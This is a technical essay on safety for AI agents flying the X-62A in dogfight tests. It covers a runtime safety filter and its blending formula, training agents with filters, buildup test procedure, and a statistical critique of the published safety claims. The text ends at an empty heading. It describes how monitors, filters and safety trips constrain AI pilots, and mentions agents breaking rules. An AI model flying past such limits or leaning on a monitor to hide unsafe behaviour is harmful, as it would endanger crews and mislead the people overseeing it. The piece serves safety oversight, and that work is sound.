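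The software predicts the backup turn from the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude, and calculates the smallest margin to any limit along the way. This margin is h. If h is positive and the aircraft can complete the turn, the aircraft is in the safe set. The filter then sends this command:

k = (1 − λ)·k_d + λ·k_b, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here k_d is the command from the pilot or agent, k_b is the backup's command, and λ is the backup's share, between 0 and 1. The constant β determines how close to the limit the filter starts to act.

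Suppose the X-62A is just below an altitude ceiling in a 45-degree bank. A load factor of 1.4 g would keep it level, but the pilot demands 4 g, which would make it climb. The command depends on the remaining margin:

| β·h | Backup's share (λ) | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.0 g |
| 3 | 5% | 3.9 g |
| 1 | 37% | 3.0 g |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.6 g |
| 0 | 100% | 1.4 g |

At β·h = 1 the blended command is 0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 1.4, or about 3.0 g. The aircraft would still climb at 3.0 g, so a single blended command does not make it safe. As it climbs, though, the margin shrinks and the backup's share grows until only the backup's command is left. By the definition of the safe set, the backup can then hold the aircraft inside the limit if the real aircraft behaves like the model.

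A large β lets the pilot fly freely until very late and then causes a sharp takeover, while a small one causes early, gentle intervention. Guardrails' developers prioritized leaving the pilot some control near the limits.

Guardrails limits the load factor itself more simply, without prediction, by changing any command above the maximum or below the minimum to the nearest permitted value.

### The flights of September 2024

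Guardrails flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | Exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, with some bouncing near the limit |
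| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then rolled hard towards it | Turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
| Geofence and floor | Descended at about 5 degrees to reach both together | Banked about 60 degrees, pulled up and stayed inside both |
| Geofence, floor and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly, once for ten minutes | Held the fence and the floor, with slight g overshoots |

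The g overshoots happened because the real controls' response is more complex than the model assumes. They did no harm at 4 g, but a team using the filter to prevent safety trips would have to set its limit somewhat below the trip threshold. The aircraft bounced because the backup's share of the blend rose as the pilot kept pushing, moving the aircraft away from the limit, then fell again as the margin grew. A filter that took control more firmly would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot less freedom.

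The aircraft also lost speed quickly in some of the tests. Guardrails does not control the throttle or check the speed, so the paper suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. A filter that enforces some limits can push the aircraft towards one it does not check. On the X-62A, the safety pilot and the trips still covered the limits that Guardrails did not.

These conditions were much gentler than a dogfight's. The g limit was less than half the 9 g an F-16 can pull, and the backup turn assumes the aircraft is upright, but fighters often are not. The calculation did not include any other aircraft.

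The results also provide little evidence of how the filter would work with an AI agent. A pilot ordered to break the limits is in some ways a severe test, but a pilot can feel the aircraft resisting and ease off. An agent trained without the filter would be flying an aircraft that no longer responds as it did in simulation, and it might push harder. An agent that sends 50 commands per second could also make the bouncing worse. Guardrails should also work with an AI agent, because its calculation does not depend on where the command comes from, but nobody has published a flight test of that.

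### Adding a second aircraft

An opponent moves, unlike the ground or a geofence, so a filter that protects against collisions must include an assumption about where the opponent will go. Guardrails could in principle provide this protection with an evasive manoeuvre as its backup and the distance to the other aircraft as an extra limit, but the paper leaves this to future work.

The most relevant research has been tested only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* combines collision and geofence limits in one filter. The filter makes the smallest change to the autopilot's command that satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h), where h is the margin to the limit, ḣ is its rate of change, and α is a function that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate depends on how much is left.

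For a tail chase, this is the kind of rule that Shield AI's pilots suggested. Suppose the margin is the distance to the opponent minus a 1,000-foot minimum, and it may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per second. At 3,000 feet the margin is 2,000 feet, so the permitted closure rate is 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots. At 1,500 feet it is 50 feet per second, or about 30 knots. A filter enforces this limit at every moment, whereas a penalty in training only discourages the AI from breaking it.

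The same rule fails in a head-on pass. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, the filter would have to act 18,600 feet away, even if the aircraft were going to pass at a safe distance. A team could base the margin on the predicted miss distance instead, but the opponent could then change the margin quickly by turning.

The filter's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however much g or thrust that takes. The paper says that capping the commands would lose the guarantee, and its simulations instead rely on tuning to keep the commands reasonable. This assumption matters more in a dogfight than in ordinary flight, because a fighter in a dogfight often has no g to spare. Guardrails avoids the problem by predicting a backup that the aircraft can fly.

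The Test Pilot School flew two test programmes with AI agents on the X-62A in April 2026. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reported them in August, when the Air Force made them public. HAVE HEAT produced the T-38 intercepts. HAVE HOLIDAYS flew another company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits that their users set, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

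The Air Force has not published which limits these rules covered, how they worked or how often they took effect. User-set limits could mean an altitude band or an area of airspace, both of which Guardrails had already handled with a human pilot. HAVE HOLIDAYS may therefore have been the missing test with an agent, but the published description is too short to confirm this.

### Training an agent with its filter

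A team that plans to fly with a filter has to decide whether the agent should also train with it. To find out, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using four kinds of filter and ten random starting points for each setup. They tested every agent with and without its filter and found that training with a filter always carried a risk that the agent would come to depend on it. Such an agent flies well only while the filter stops its mistakes. If the filter fails in flight, the safety pilot has to deal with an agent that never learned to avoid the limit.

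More recent simulations support training with the filter. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), simulated air taxis that trained with a filter did better on every measure than those that trained without one. The filter kept all of them apart unless they started too close together. The most efficient group had both the filter and a penalty for getting into situations where a conflict was likely. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter from training on three simple control tasks. One measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled, and the reward alone could not compensate.

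These results are consistent if the filter stays on in flight, because an agent's dependence on it does harm only when the filter is missing. Hamilton and colleagues also found reason for caution about claims that safe training methods improve performance. Many of the earlier studies they repeated had given the ordinary agents harder starting positions or less tuning, and almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared under equal conditions.

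For an aircraft like the X-62A, the sensible approach is to train the AI with both the filter and a penalty, then test every new version in simulation with the filter off. That test shows what the crew would face if the filter failed.

### Choosing between training, a filter and a trip

The choice depends on how well engineers can predict the breach, and on how much time remains when it becomes likely.

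| Limit | Main tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Filter, with a trip behind it | Cutting off a command is simple, and the X-62A has flown it |
| Angle of attack, sideslip, control-surface limits | Trip, with training to stay clear | A breach can mean loss of control, and the trips have a long record |
| Altitude floor and airspace boundary | Filter, with the crew behind it | The limit does not move, so a backup turn is easy to predict |
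| Closure rate in a tail chase | Training, with the crew behind it | The crew has several seconds to act, and a filter has only worked in simulation |
| Miss distance in a head-on pass | Starting positions and the crew | No filter for this has flown, and the opponent can change the miss distance |
| Rules of conduct, such as passing on the right | Training | Another pilot relies on the agent to follow them, and a trip would come too late |

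The agent's training floor, the filter's floor and the altitude at which the crew stops the fight work best when they are well separated. Suppose the crew stops the fight at 10,000 feet, the filter's floor is 10,500 and 1/β is 250 feet. In level flight, the backup's share of the command is 0.2 percent at 12,000 feet, 14 percent at 11,000 and 100 percent at 10,500. The filter will rarely affect an agent trained to stay above 12,000 feet, and if the filter fails, the crew still has 500 feet between the filter's floor and their own limit. If the training floor were 11,000 feet, the filter would change the agent's commands in ordinary fighting.

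The trips are still needed when a filter is in place. Guardrails sends its commands through the same Lockheed Martin layer that hosts the agents, so one fault there could disable both the agent and its filter. The trips sit below that layer and would still work. A safety plan can use the filter to lose fewer test points, but it should rely on the trips and the crew for safety, at least until engineers have checked the filter as thoroughly as the trips.

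The team should also record how much of every command came from the filter. An agent that stayed above the floor in 50 fights may have learned to do so, or the filter may have pulled it up each time. Without this record, the team can't tell which happened and could move on to harder manoeuvres in the false belief that the agent can stay above the floor on its own.

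## Building up from simulation to head-on passes

Flight testers use buildup to decide when an agent is ready for something harder. They fly the least risky conditions first and move on only when the results match their predictions. The X-62A team built up from computer simulation to head-on passes with a crewed F-16, with about ten months of flying. Engineers changed the agents throughout.

### Prediction, small steps and stopping rules

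To check whether a modified aircraft is free of dangerous vibration at 600 knots, a team might start at 450 knots, compare the measured vibration with the calculated value, and then try 475. Each match makes the next prediction more believable, and a mismatch shows up while the aircraft is still well short of the dangerous speed. The team changes one condition at a time because, if it raised the speed and lowered the altitude together, it couldn't tell which change had caused an unexpected result.

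Under the Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022), a team must define how its test will approach a hazardous or unknown condition. If the team has no prediction, or a doubtful one, it may need to approach in smaller steps. The policy recommends written criteria for when to continue "or more importantly when to stop".

Crews fly from test cards, which list the steps of each test point. They may reorder approved cards, but an order that breaks the buildup needs a new safety review. Adding an intermediate step counts as a minor change, but dropping a step from a safety buildup does not. The rule is most useful late in a test window, when bad weather has used up flights and the team is tempted to skip ahead.

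AIAA (1999), the American professional society for aerospace engineers, describes the wider cycle, in which the team uses simulation to plan the flights, uses the flight results to improve the simulation, and repeats the process many times. One name for this cycle is "predict-test-compare".

A dogfight is harder to predict than vibration. Both aircraft react to each other, so a small difference at the start can grow into a completely different fight. The team therefore has to predict a spread of results. It can run the planned engagement a thousand times in simulation with slightly different starts, and record the lowest altitude, the highest g, the closest distance and the fastest closure rate in each run. An invented set of criteria might then look like this:

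| Result of the live engagement | Decision |
|---|---|
| Inside the limits and inside the predicted spread | Go on, after an agreed number of such results |
| Spoiled, for example because position data dropped out | Repeat |
| Inside the limits, but milder than the predicted spread | Repeat, and correct the simulation before going on |
| Worse than predicted, or a limit broken | Stop |

In the last case, the Air Force Test Center requires the team to stop the affected test points, although unrelated ones can continue if an independent safety officer agrees. Before resuming the affected points, the team must amend the safety plan and explain the cause, but the explanation can be a hypothesis. This requirement is weak for a neural network because an explanation such as "the agent misjudged the closure rate" is easy to write but hard to check.

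Two comparisons after each flight would make the explanation more reliable. Engineers can feed the recorded flight data to the agent on the ground and check whether it gives the same commands as it did in the air. They can also feed the recorded commands to the simulated aircraft and check whether it follows the same path. A mismatch in the commands suggests a problem in the agent's software or its computer, and a mismatch in the path suggests a problem in the simulator.

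### Simulation and ground tests

Search describes the steps that ACE teams completed before live flight. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the agent flies a simulated aircraft on ordinary computers. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, it runs on or through real equipment, but the flight is still simulated. The teams also used constructive modelling, in which a computer generates the other aircraft. Training for ACE could take years, but a team from the Air Force's AI partnership with MIT, formed in 2022, took a new kind of neural network to live flight within six months, which Search presents as fast.

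Software tests can reveal bad tactics and broken rules, and hardware tests can reveal faults such as a late command or a wrong unit. Valpiani said the team moved to live engagements only when simulations showed that the AI was routinely safe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He told Eddins, in *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development*, that the school assesses agents against human pilots' training rules both in simulation and in the X-62A.

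Shield AI has published the benchmarks it used to judge readiness for live flight. In simulation, its agent had to kill the opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun. "Near-zero" safety violations were a priority, but the company gives no figure. Shield AI is describing its own product, and its account leaves out the agent's actual scores.

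Whether an agent passes the two main benchmarks depends heavily on its opponent. Suppose the agent fought a copy of itself, with one starting behind the other. If the attacker killed the defender in more than 90 percent of fights, the agent would pass the offensive benchmark but fail the defensive one. To pass both from similar starts, it has to face weaker opponents. Shield AI trained its agents against a league of increasingly capable opponents but does not specify which ones it used for the benchmarks.

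A high kill rate is also poor evidence of safety. An agent that rushes in for a gun shot may kill more often, and test pilots complained of that behaviour in early flights. The published benchmarks omit fights that begin nose to nose, the most dangerous setup.

Simulation can test the safety criterion more thoroughly than any other. If an agent flies 30,000 simulated fights without breaking a rule, its true rate of violations is below one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Shield AI says its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day, so 30,000 is a small number. But the result holds only for the simulated aircraft and opponents.

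### Simulated opponents in the air

The December 2022 flights used a real aircraft instead of a simulated one, but the opponents were still simulated. The agents commanded the X-62A's stick, rudder and throttle, and the crew felt the g-forces. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries. DARPA reports that crews varied the starting conditions, the simulated adversaries and the simulated weapons.

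Closure rate posed no danger in these fights because the opponent was simulated and the agent could fly straight through it. A team can use a simulated opponent to measure collision risk before a second crew is in the air, by flying head-on passes and counting how many would have broken a 1,000-foot minimum. DARPA has not published the starting positions, so it is unclear whether the ACE team did this in December.

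The flights differed in some ways from the simulations, as Hefron expected. Gray later told Copp that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork". Engineers put the flight data back into the simulator, as in the cycle AIAA describes.

Much less is public about the April 2023 window. Defense News groups it with the December window, before the X-62A flew against a human-flown jet, so the opponents were probably still simulated. It let the team check corrections engineers made over the winter. Between the two windows, in January 2023, the Test Pilot School used ground simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A.

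When the tests moved to a crewed F-16 in September, a human replaced the software opponent, the opponent's position came from another aircraft with some error and delay, and a collision became possible. Hobbs and colleagues' plan for a formation test allows for an intermediate step, in which a person flies the other aircraft in a ground simulator and the test aircraft receives its position as though it were in the sky. This introduces human behaviour without a second jet. The ACE team has not described such a step in flight, though it may have flown one.

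A team planning a similar test could also check the position data separately before the two aircraft start to fight. The F-16 would fly a planned path several thousand feet above or below the X-62A while engineers compared the reported position with the true one.

### Why the team started with defence

Lt. Col. Karlen gave the order of the September flights as "first defensive, then offensive then high-aspect nose-to-nose engagements", according to The War Zone. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the move towards offence as gradual, which suggests intermediate setups. It also says Test Pilot School students played a major part in designing the tests. Officials gave only a general reason for flying defence first, which was to build confidence in flight safety.

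In every setup the agent flew the aircraft with the same three controls. The crew chose the agent, and in the 2024 dogfights people also locked on to the target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The setups differed in who controlled the closure rate.

If two aircraft fly at the same speed V and the attacker points straight at the defender, the closure rate is V(1 − cos A), where A is the aspect angle. At 500 knots this gives:

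| Aspect angle | Closure rate | Time to cover 3,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 knots | No closure |
| 30 degrees | 67 knots | 27 seconds |
| 60 degrees | 250 knots | 7 seconds |
| 90 degrees | 500 knots | 3.6 seconds |
| 180 degrees | 1,000 knots | 1.8 seconds |

When the agent defends, the F-16 starts behind it at a low aspect angle. The F-16 pilot can see the X-62A ahead, decides how fast to close, can break off at any time, and has flown the same attack against human defenders many times. The agent's task takes it away from the F-16, so most of its mistakes would waste height or speed without risking a collision. If a safety trip disconnects the agent in a hard turn, the X-62A straightens out, which usually lowers the closure rate.

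The agent can still create a dangerous closure rate, because a defender's standard response is to turn hard towards the attacker. Suppose the X-62A starts 6,000 feet ahead, both aircraft fly at 500 knots, and the agent turns at 7 g while the pilot keeps the F-16 pointed at it. After six seconds the aspect angle is about 60 degrees, and the closure rate has risen from zero to about 260 knots. After nine seconds the aircraft are about 3,300 feet apart and closing at about 360 knots, a rate at which they would meet in five to six seconds.

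A good defender also tries to make the attacker overshoot, or fly past. In an overshoot the aircraft cross paths at close range, and the agent may then reverse its turn to get behind the F-16. The safety pilot has the worst view in this setup, looking back over a shoulder under high g. Defenders also tend to trade height for speed, so the agent is more likely to descend towards the altitude floor.

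Starting with defence is therefore safer only if the attacker is disciplined and the aircraft begin the first fights far apart. A defensive start at 3,000 feet, with the agent free to manoeuvre, could easily be riskier than an offensive start at 9,000 feet against an F-16 flying a gentle planned turn. A careful team would order its test points by role, distance and how freely the opponent may manoeuvre. It could begin with the "limited" fights in the training rules and allow unlimited ones later.

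### Offence and head-on passes

In the offensive setups, the agent took over the attacking role from the F-16 pilot. It pointed the X-62A at a crewed aircraft and chose how fast to close. The F-16 pilot now had the X-62A behind, where it is hard to see, and could predict its moves only from experience of how the agent flew. The one behavioural problem known from the X-62A flights, the agent's aggressive closing for gun shots, belongs to this role, which is probably not a coincidence.

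The defending F-16 pilot could still escape by easing the turn and flying away, which lowers the aspect angle and brings the closure rate down towards the difference between the two aircraft's speeds. In a tail chase, the safety pilot in the X-62A also had several seconds to react.

Neither pilot has such an exit in a head-on pass, because both aircraft contribute to the closure rate and slowing one hardly changes it. Each side also has to know which way the other will go, so the agent has to keep right well before the pass, as human pilots do.

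| Setup | Who controls the closure rate | Effect of disconnecting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Mostly the F-16 pilot | X-62A flies straighter, and the closure rate usually falls |
| Offensive | Mostly the agent | X-62A stops chasing, but the safety pilot may still have to turn away |
| High-aspect | Both aircraft together | X-62A keeps approaching unless the safety pilot turns in time |

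The last column is a good reason to put head-on passes at the end. In the earlier setups, switching the agent off removes much of the danger it created. That helps less in a head-on pass, so the crew need to have learned beforehand how the agent flies and how long a takeover takes in practice.

### When a step goes badly

The best-documented failure comes from a much smaller aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes a neural network that had to steer an interceptor into its target. The first flights went badly, either because the network could not control the real aircraft as it had the simulated one or because the aircraft was not sensing the target well enough.

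The researchers separated the two by giving the network a virtual target. They flew six engagements against a stationary target and then eight against a moving one. In the first of those eight, the interceptor passed within 0.3 metres of the target, so the network could evidently control the aircraft. In this kind of reverse buildup, a team goes back to a simpler test and adds the difficulties again one by one.

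The flights also exposed a gap in the training. Simulated engagements ended when the interceptor reached its target, but real ones continued. The network flew the interceptor through the target's position and then turned aggressively to find the target again.

Dogfighting agents could have the same weakness. The simulated fights in the AlphaDogfight Trials ended when one aircraft was destroyed, so an agent trained that way never learns what to do after a kill. In the air, it would still be close behind the F-16. The crew should disconnect it as soon as someone calls the kill, or engineers should train it to turn away.

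On the X-62A, engineers responded to the aggressive gun attacks with the closure-rate rule. Shield AI calls this approach "fly-fix-fly" and says engineers refined agents from one flight to the next. The company does not say which setup the corrected agent flew first. The sensible choice is the setup where the problem appeared, flown from a longer starting distance, rather than the next setup on the plan.

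A later X-62A project showed that careful simulation can still miss unexpected behaviour. In the 2025 project, Have Remy, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin tested agents that dodged simulated missiles. The best of dozens of agents moved from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation, and students then sat in a simulator cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents reached the aircraft. On one flight, according to Aerospace America, the agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing, so the crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

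The surprise was more unpleasant than dangerous because no second aircraft was involved, but it could matter more in a dogfight. Pilots predict where an opponent will go partly from the direction of its bank, and this aircraft turned the opposite way. Limits on altitude, distance and g would not necessarily catch such a manoeuvre. A team that wants predictable flying should check simulation results for it, for instance by counting turns made at negative g, and have F-16 pilots watch recordings before they fly against the agent.

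### What survives when engineers retrain the agent

Buildup depends on the aircraft staying the same from one flight to the next, but the ACE agents changed almost every day. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the software overnight and had the aircraft ready to fly the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight.

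Shield AI told The Aviationist that more than 30,000 of those lines, and changes to up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent, came in one four-week window. Neither number measures how differently an agent flew. Retraining usually alters every parameter at least slightly, so 8 million is probably the size of the largest network. A retrained agent may fly almost exactly as before, or it may have a new behavior that appears only in one kind of pass.

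Changes during testing are normal, and according to GlobalSpec's *Flight Testing of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, they can affect results a team already has. After an ordinary change, such as a stiffer wing panel, engineers can work out which results to recheck. They cannot do this reliably after retraining a neural network, because it uses the same parameters in every situation. Training that makes the agent gentler in a tail chase could also change how it defends.

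Each version flies few live engagements before engineers replace it. If a version flies five without breaking a rule, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as 45 percent, since a version with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of five clean engagements (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Clean flights by earlier versions help only if the versions behave alike, which is uncertain. The flights are better evidence about the simulator. If it predicted them well, its results for the next version deserve more trust.

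| Evidence | After retraining | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips and basic flight controls | Still valid if the agent's software cannot affect them | Normal preflight checks |
| Connection between agent and aircraft | Valid while inputs, outputs and timing stay the same | A short run on the aircraft on the ground |
| Accuracy of the simulator | Valid for conditions that earlier flights covered | Check whether the new agent flies in other conditions |
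| Crew's practice in takeovers and radio calls | Mostly valid | Brief what has changed |
| Kill rates and rule violations | No longer valid | The full set of simulated fights |
| Pilots' sense of how the agent flies | Doubtful | A simulator session, then an easy live setup |

Evidence about the aircraft itself holds up best when the AI pilot changes, because of how engineers divided the system. Shield AI says its software can stay separate from the aircraft, so engineers can verify and certify the aircraft without the AI pilot. Search says the agents' inputs, outputs and task were also fixed in ACE. He considers this a constraint on research, but it meant a new network could use a connection the team had already tested.

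The simulator's accuracy is easier to overestimate. If earlier agents never flew below 250 knots, their flights provide no evidence of how well the simulator models the aircraft below that speed. A retrained agent that tends to slow down and pull hard would leave the tested region, even if its simulated scores are excellent. Engineers can detect this by plotting the speeds, angles of attack and distances from the new agent's simulated fights and comparing them with those from past flights.

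Most of the repeat checks can be run in one night. The full set of simulated fights should include every situation that has caused trouble before. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), Lockheed Martin said its engineers tested updates to the missile-evasion agents in hours and then sent them to the X-62A in the field. Shield AI describes simulators in which pilots can rehearse with the exact AI they will fly with, but as part of its plans for future aircraft.

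If an engagement and the return to the starting position take five minutes, an hour of fighting allows twelve engagements. A live check with one pass against a simulated opponent, two long-range defensive starts and one offensive start would use a third of them. Because several companies' agents share the aircraft, a team that repeated the check for each new version would have little time left for new test points.

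The team could argue that none of this is needed for safety, because its safety case rested on the trips and the crew. That is why Gray could call every flight low risk. On that view, the buildup trained the crews and tested their procedures, which do not change when a network does. The argument is strong for g and angle of attack, and fairly strong for defensive starts at long range. It is weakest for head-on passes, where the crew had only seconds to react. The War Zone reports that the safety trips included code to help avoid midair collisions, but the aircraft's own trips probably did not track the other jet, so safety in a head-on pass also depends on how the agent flies.

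The buildup rules alone do not ensure that the software version flying a head-on pass has flown the easier setups. A crew could fly the defensive cards with one version on Monday and the head-on cards with another on Tuesday, and still follow the correct order. A safety plan can prevent this by requiring the version used in a head-on pass to have completed the easier setups itself. Engineers could then change the agents nightly during the defensive and early offensive flights, and freeze them before the head-on flights. If a fault appeared after the freeze, they would have to choose between flying with a known weakness and going back several steps. The ACE team has not published whether it froze any version.

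Copp reported that the X-62A had made about two dozen more flights like the first dogfight by early May 2024, and that it came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16 while carrying Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several test runs that day, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

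## Reading the safety record

The public case that the X-62A dogfights were safe relies mostly on two statements from April 2024. In the official release, Kohler wrote that test pilots "did not have to activate the safety switch" during the dogfights. In DARPA's video, a speaker whom The Debrief identifies as Valpiani said that "in this test campaign, there were no violations of the training rules". Both are probably true, but they concern different events and different flights, and neither covers the automatic safety trips.

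### Three counts

A takeover by a person, an automatic trip and a broken training rule can each happen without the other two. If the agent pulls too hard while the F-16 is three miles away, the monitor disconnects it, even though nobody has touched a switch and the agent has broken no training rule. If the agent passes the F-16 at 450 feet in a gentle turn, it breaks the ordinary 500-foot separation rule, but the automatic trips probably do not track the other jet, and the safety pilot may react too late. A cautious safety pilot may also disconnect an agent that would have missed the F-16 by half a mile.

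| Count | Published result | Flights covered | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by a person | None needed | The dogfights, and possibly the earlier flights | Kohler; Hefron, at a press conference |
| Automatic safety trips | No number found | None | Nobody |
| Violations of the training rules | None | "This test campaign" | Valpiani, in DARPA's video |

No count of safety trips has come to light in the releases and press reports that carry the two statements, in Shield AI's case study, or elsewhere. Gray described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, but his description could refer to any flight in the aircraft's long history.

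The missing trip count matters because a trip hands the aircraft to the safety pilot without anyone activating a switch, so Kohler could have written the same sentence after thirty trips or none. No trips would suggest that the agents had learned to stay well inside the flight envelope, whereas thirty would mean that they relied heavily on the monitor to keep them there.

The words "did not have to" are also open to interpretation, because a person takes the controls at the end of every AI engagement. In the 2025 missile-evasion tests on the X-62A, the crew took over once the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit by it or exceeded safety parameters, according to Aerospace America. Only exceeding safety parameters is a safety event. Testers therefore need a written rule, made before the flights, for which takeovers to count. Otherwise, if a pilot disconnects the agent as a precaution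 and later decides this was unnecessary, the takeover can be left out of the record.

### Which flights the statements cover

Kohler's statement that there were no takeovers covers only the dogfights in September 2023. His release also mentions 21 test flights, but in a sentence about software changes, so "no takeovers in 21 flights" combines two separate facts.

Two magazines report Hefron's remark that the crew never had to take over, but they differ on what it covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine applies it to 21 missions flown before the dogfights. Aerospace America reports it alongside the September trials and applies it to the two pilots aboard each flight. If both are right, nobody needed to take over at any point in the campaign. More likely, the reporters understood the same remark differently, in which case the two articles do not confirm each other.

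Valpiani's phrase "this test campaign" probably means all three test windows, which total 21 flights by The War Zone's count, but he could have meant only the 2023 tests or only the dogfights. DARPA's written announcement contains neither safety statement.

An agent could break an altitude rule on any of the flights, but only the September flights tested the rules on separation from the F-16, because the opponent was simulated on the other flights.

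The training rules are also looser than the limits the team probably used. A pass at 700 feet would break the 1,000-foot knock-it-off criterion that Shield AI lists, but not the ordinary 500-foot rule. Neither statement reflects the agent's aggressive gun attacks on early flights.

Some accounts of the tests make stronger claims. Breaking Defense reports that the aircraft "never violated human norms for safe flight", and FLYING concludes that the AI "flew just as safely as a human pilot". The Air Force Test Center's account of Kendall's flight in May 2024 says the controls were untouched for the whole flight. That cannot be literally true, because someone has to fly the takeoff before the crew can switch on the system that lets an agent fly.

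### What a run of clean flights can prove

If every flight has the same chance p of a violation and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean flights | Shortcut (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
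|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 21 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 21 flights without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 13 percent per flight. An agent that broke a rule on one flight in eight would complete 21 flights without a violation about 6 percent of the time.

The bound is looser for the dogfights because nobody has published the number of flights or engagements. Breaking Defense reports only that the trials took place over a couple of weeks. The bound would be 26 percent with ten flights and 45 percent with five. The head-on passes came last, so they were probably only some of the engagements.

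Counting engagements instead of flights makes the record look stronger than it is, because engagements on the same flight often share a software version, crew, opponent and weather, and so are not independent. If each of the 21 flights had included ten engagements, treating 210 clean engagements as independent would give an upper bound of 1.4 percent. The right figure lies between that and the bound from counting flights, but nobody outside the team can work out where without the logs.

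The Air Force was more open about the 2026 tests, in which the X-62A's agents made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist. But that number counts only the intercepts the agents carried out. Calculating a safety rate also requires the number they attempted and how each attempt ended.

The calculation also assumes one fixed rate, but engineers changed the agents almost daily. If the rate varied from flight to flight, 21 clean flights would still cap the average at about 13 percent, because a clean run is less likely with varying rates than with a constant rate of the same average. The flights put almost no cap on the rate for any single version. A version that flew only once could have had a rate of 95 percent if all the others were perfect, and the flights don't limit the rate for versions that engineers load later.

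The team also chose test conditions for safety, and the early setups gave the crew plenty of room. The bound holds only for that mix of conditions. The rate could be much higher in a harder mix, and we could not tell from these flights.

Officials decided what to announce seven months after the dogfights, when they already knew the results. A test campaign produces dozens of possible counts, and some will be zero by luck. Nothing suggests that the team picked its two statements because those counts happened to be zero, but readers cannot rule that out without the other counts.

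Collision risk is even harder to establish by counting clean flights. The Test Center's risk matrix allows a medium rating for a fatal hazard only if the chance of it occurring is at most 0.1 percent over the whole test. For a campaign of 21 flights, that is about one in 21,000 per flight, and showing it by flying alone would take some 63,000 clean flights. The team therefore has to base its rating on engineering arguments about the aircraft and the crew.

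The clean record does rule out an agent that often breaks the rules, though. An agent that broke a rule on half its flights would have had about one chance in two million of completing 21 without a violation. This matters because the winner of the 2020 simulated trials made head-on attacks that the training rules forbid. The X-62A's agents stayed within the rules, whether because of their training, the software around them or the setups they flew.

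The record is much weaker evidence of how the agent compares with human pilots. Suppose humans break a rule on 1 percent of such flights and the agent on 5 percent. The humans would complete 21 clean flights 81 percent of the time and the agent 34 percent, so a clean run would be only 2.4 times as likely for the humans.

### What the team set out to show

Much of this criticism misses the claim the team made. Kohler's release presents the dogfights as proof that people can use such AI safely in aerospace, and Valpiani said in the video that the team had shown "this can be done safely and responsibly". That is mainly a claim about the test method, which includes the safety trips and the safety pilot, so a trip that stopped a bad manoeuvre would support it.

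Another Air Force test team took the same approach with the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that machine-learning agents first flew in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the team's hazard analysis. The team treated the agent as a black box that might do anything at any time, then asked whether the protections around it could handle every situation.

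The team judged the protections effective but imperfect. Limiters capped each command from the agent, but they could not stop dangerous combinations of commands or oscillations that grew over time. The team also could not test the automatic cut-off without flying the aircraft up to the real limits. A long run of clean flights could have missed both weaknesses, because they would show up only if the agent happened to misbehave in particular ways.

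The absence of takeovers is weak evidence for the claim about testing. If no safety pilot had to intervene in the dogfights, those flights did not show whether one could intervene in time with a real F-16 close by.

Valpiani went further, saying that the lack of violations demonstrated the potential of machine learning for future aerospace applications. That claim about the agents needs evidence on how much of the safe flying was due to them.

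### What to log and publish

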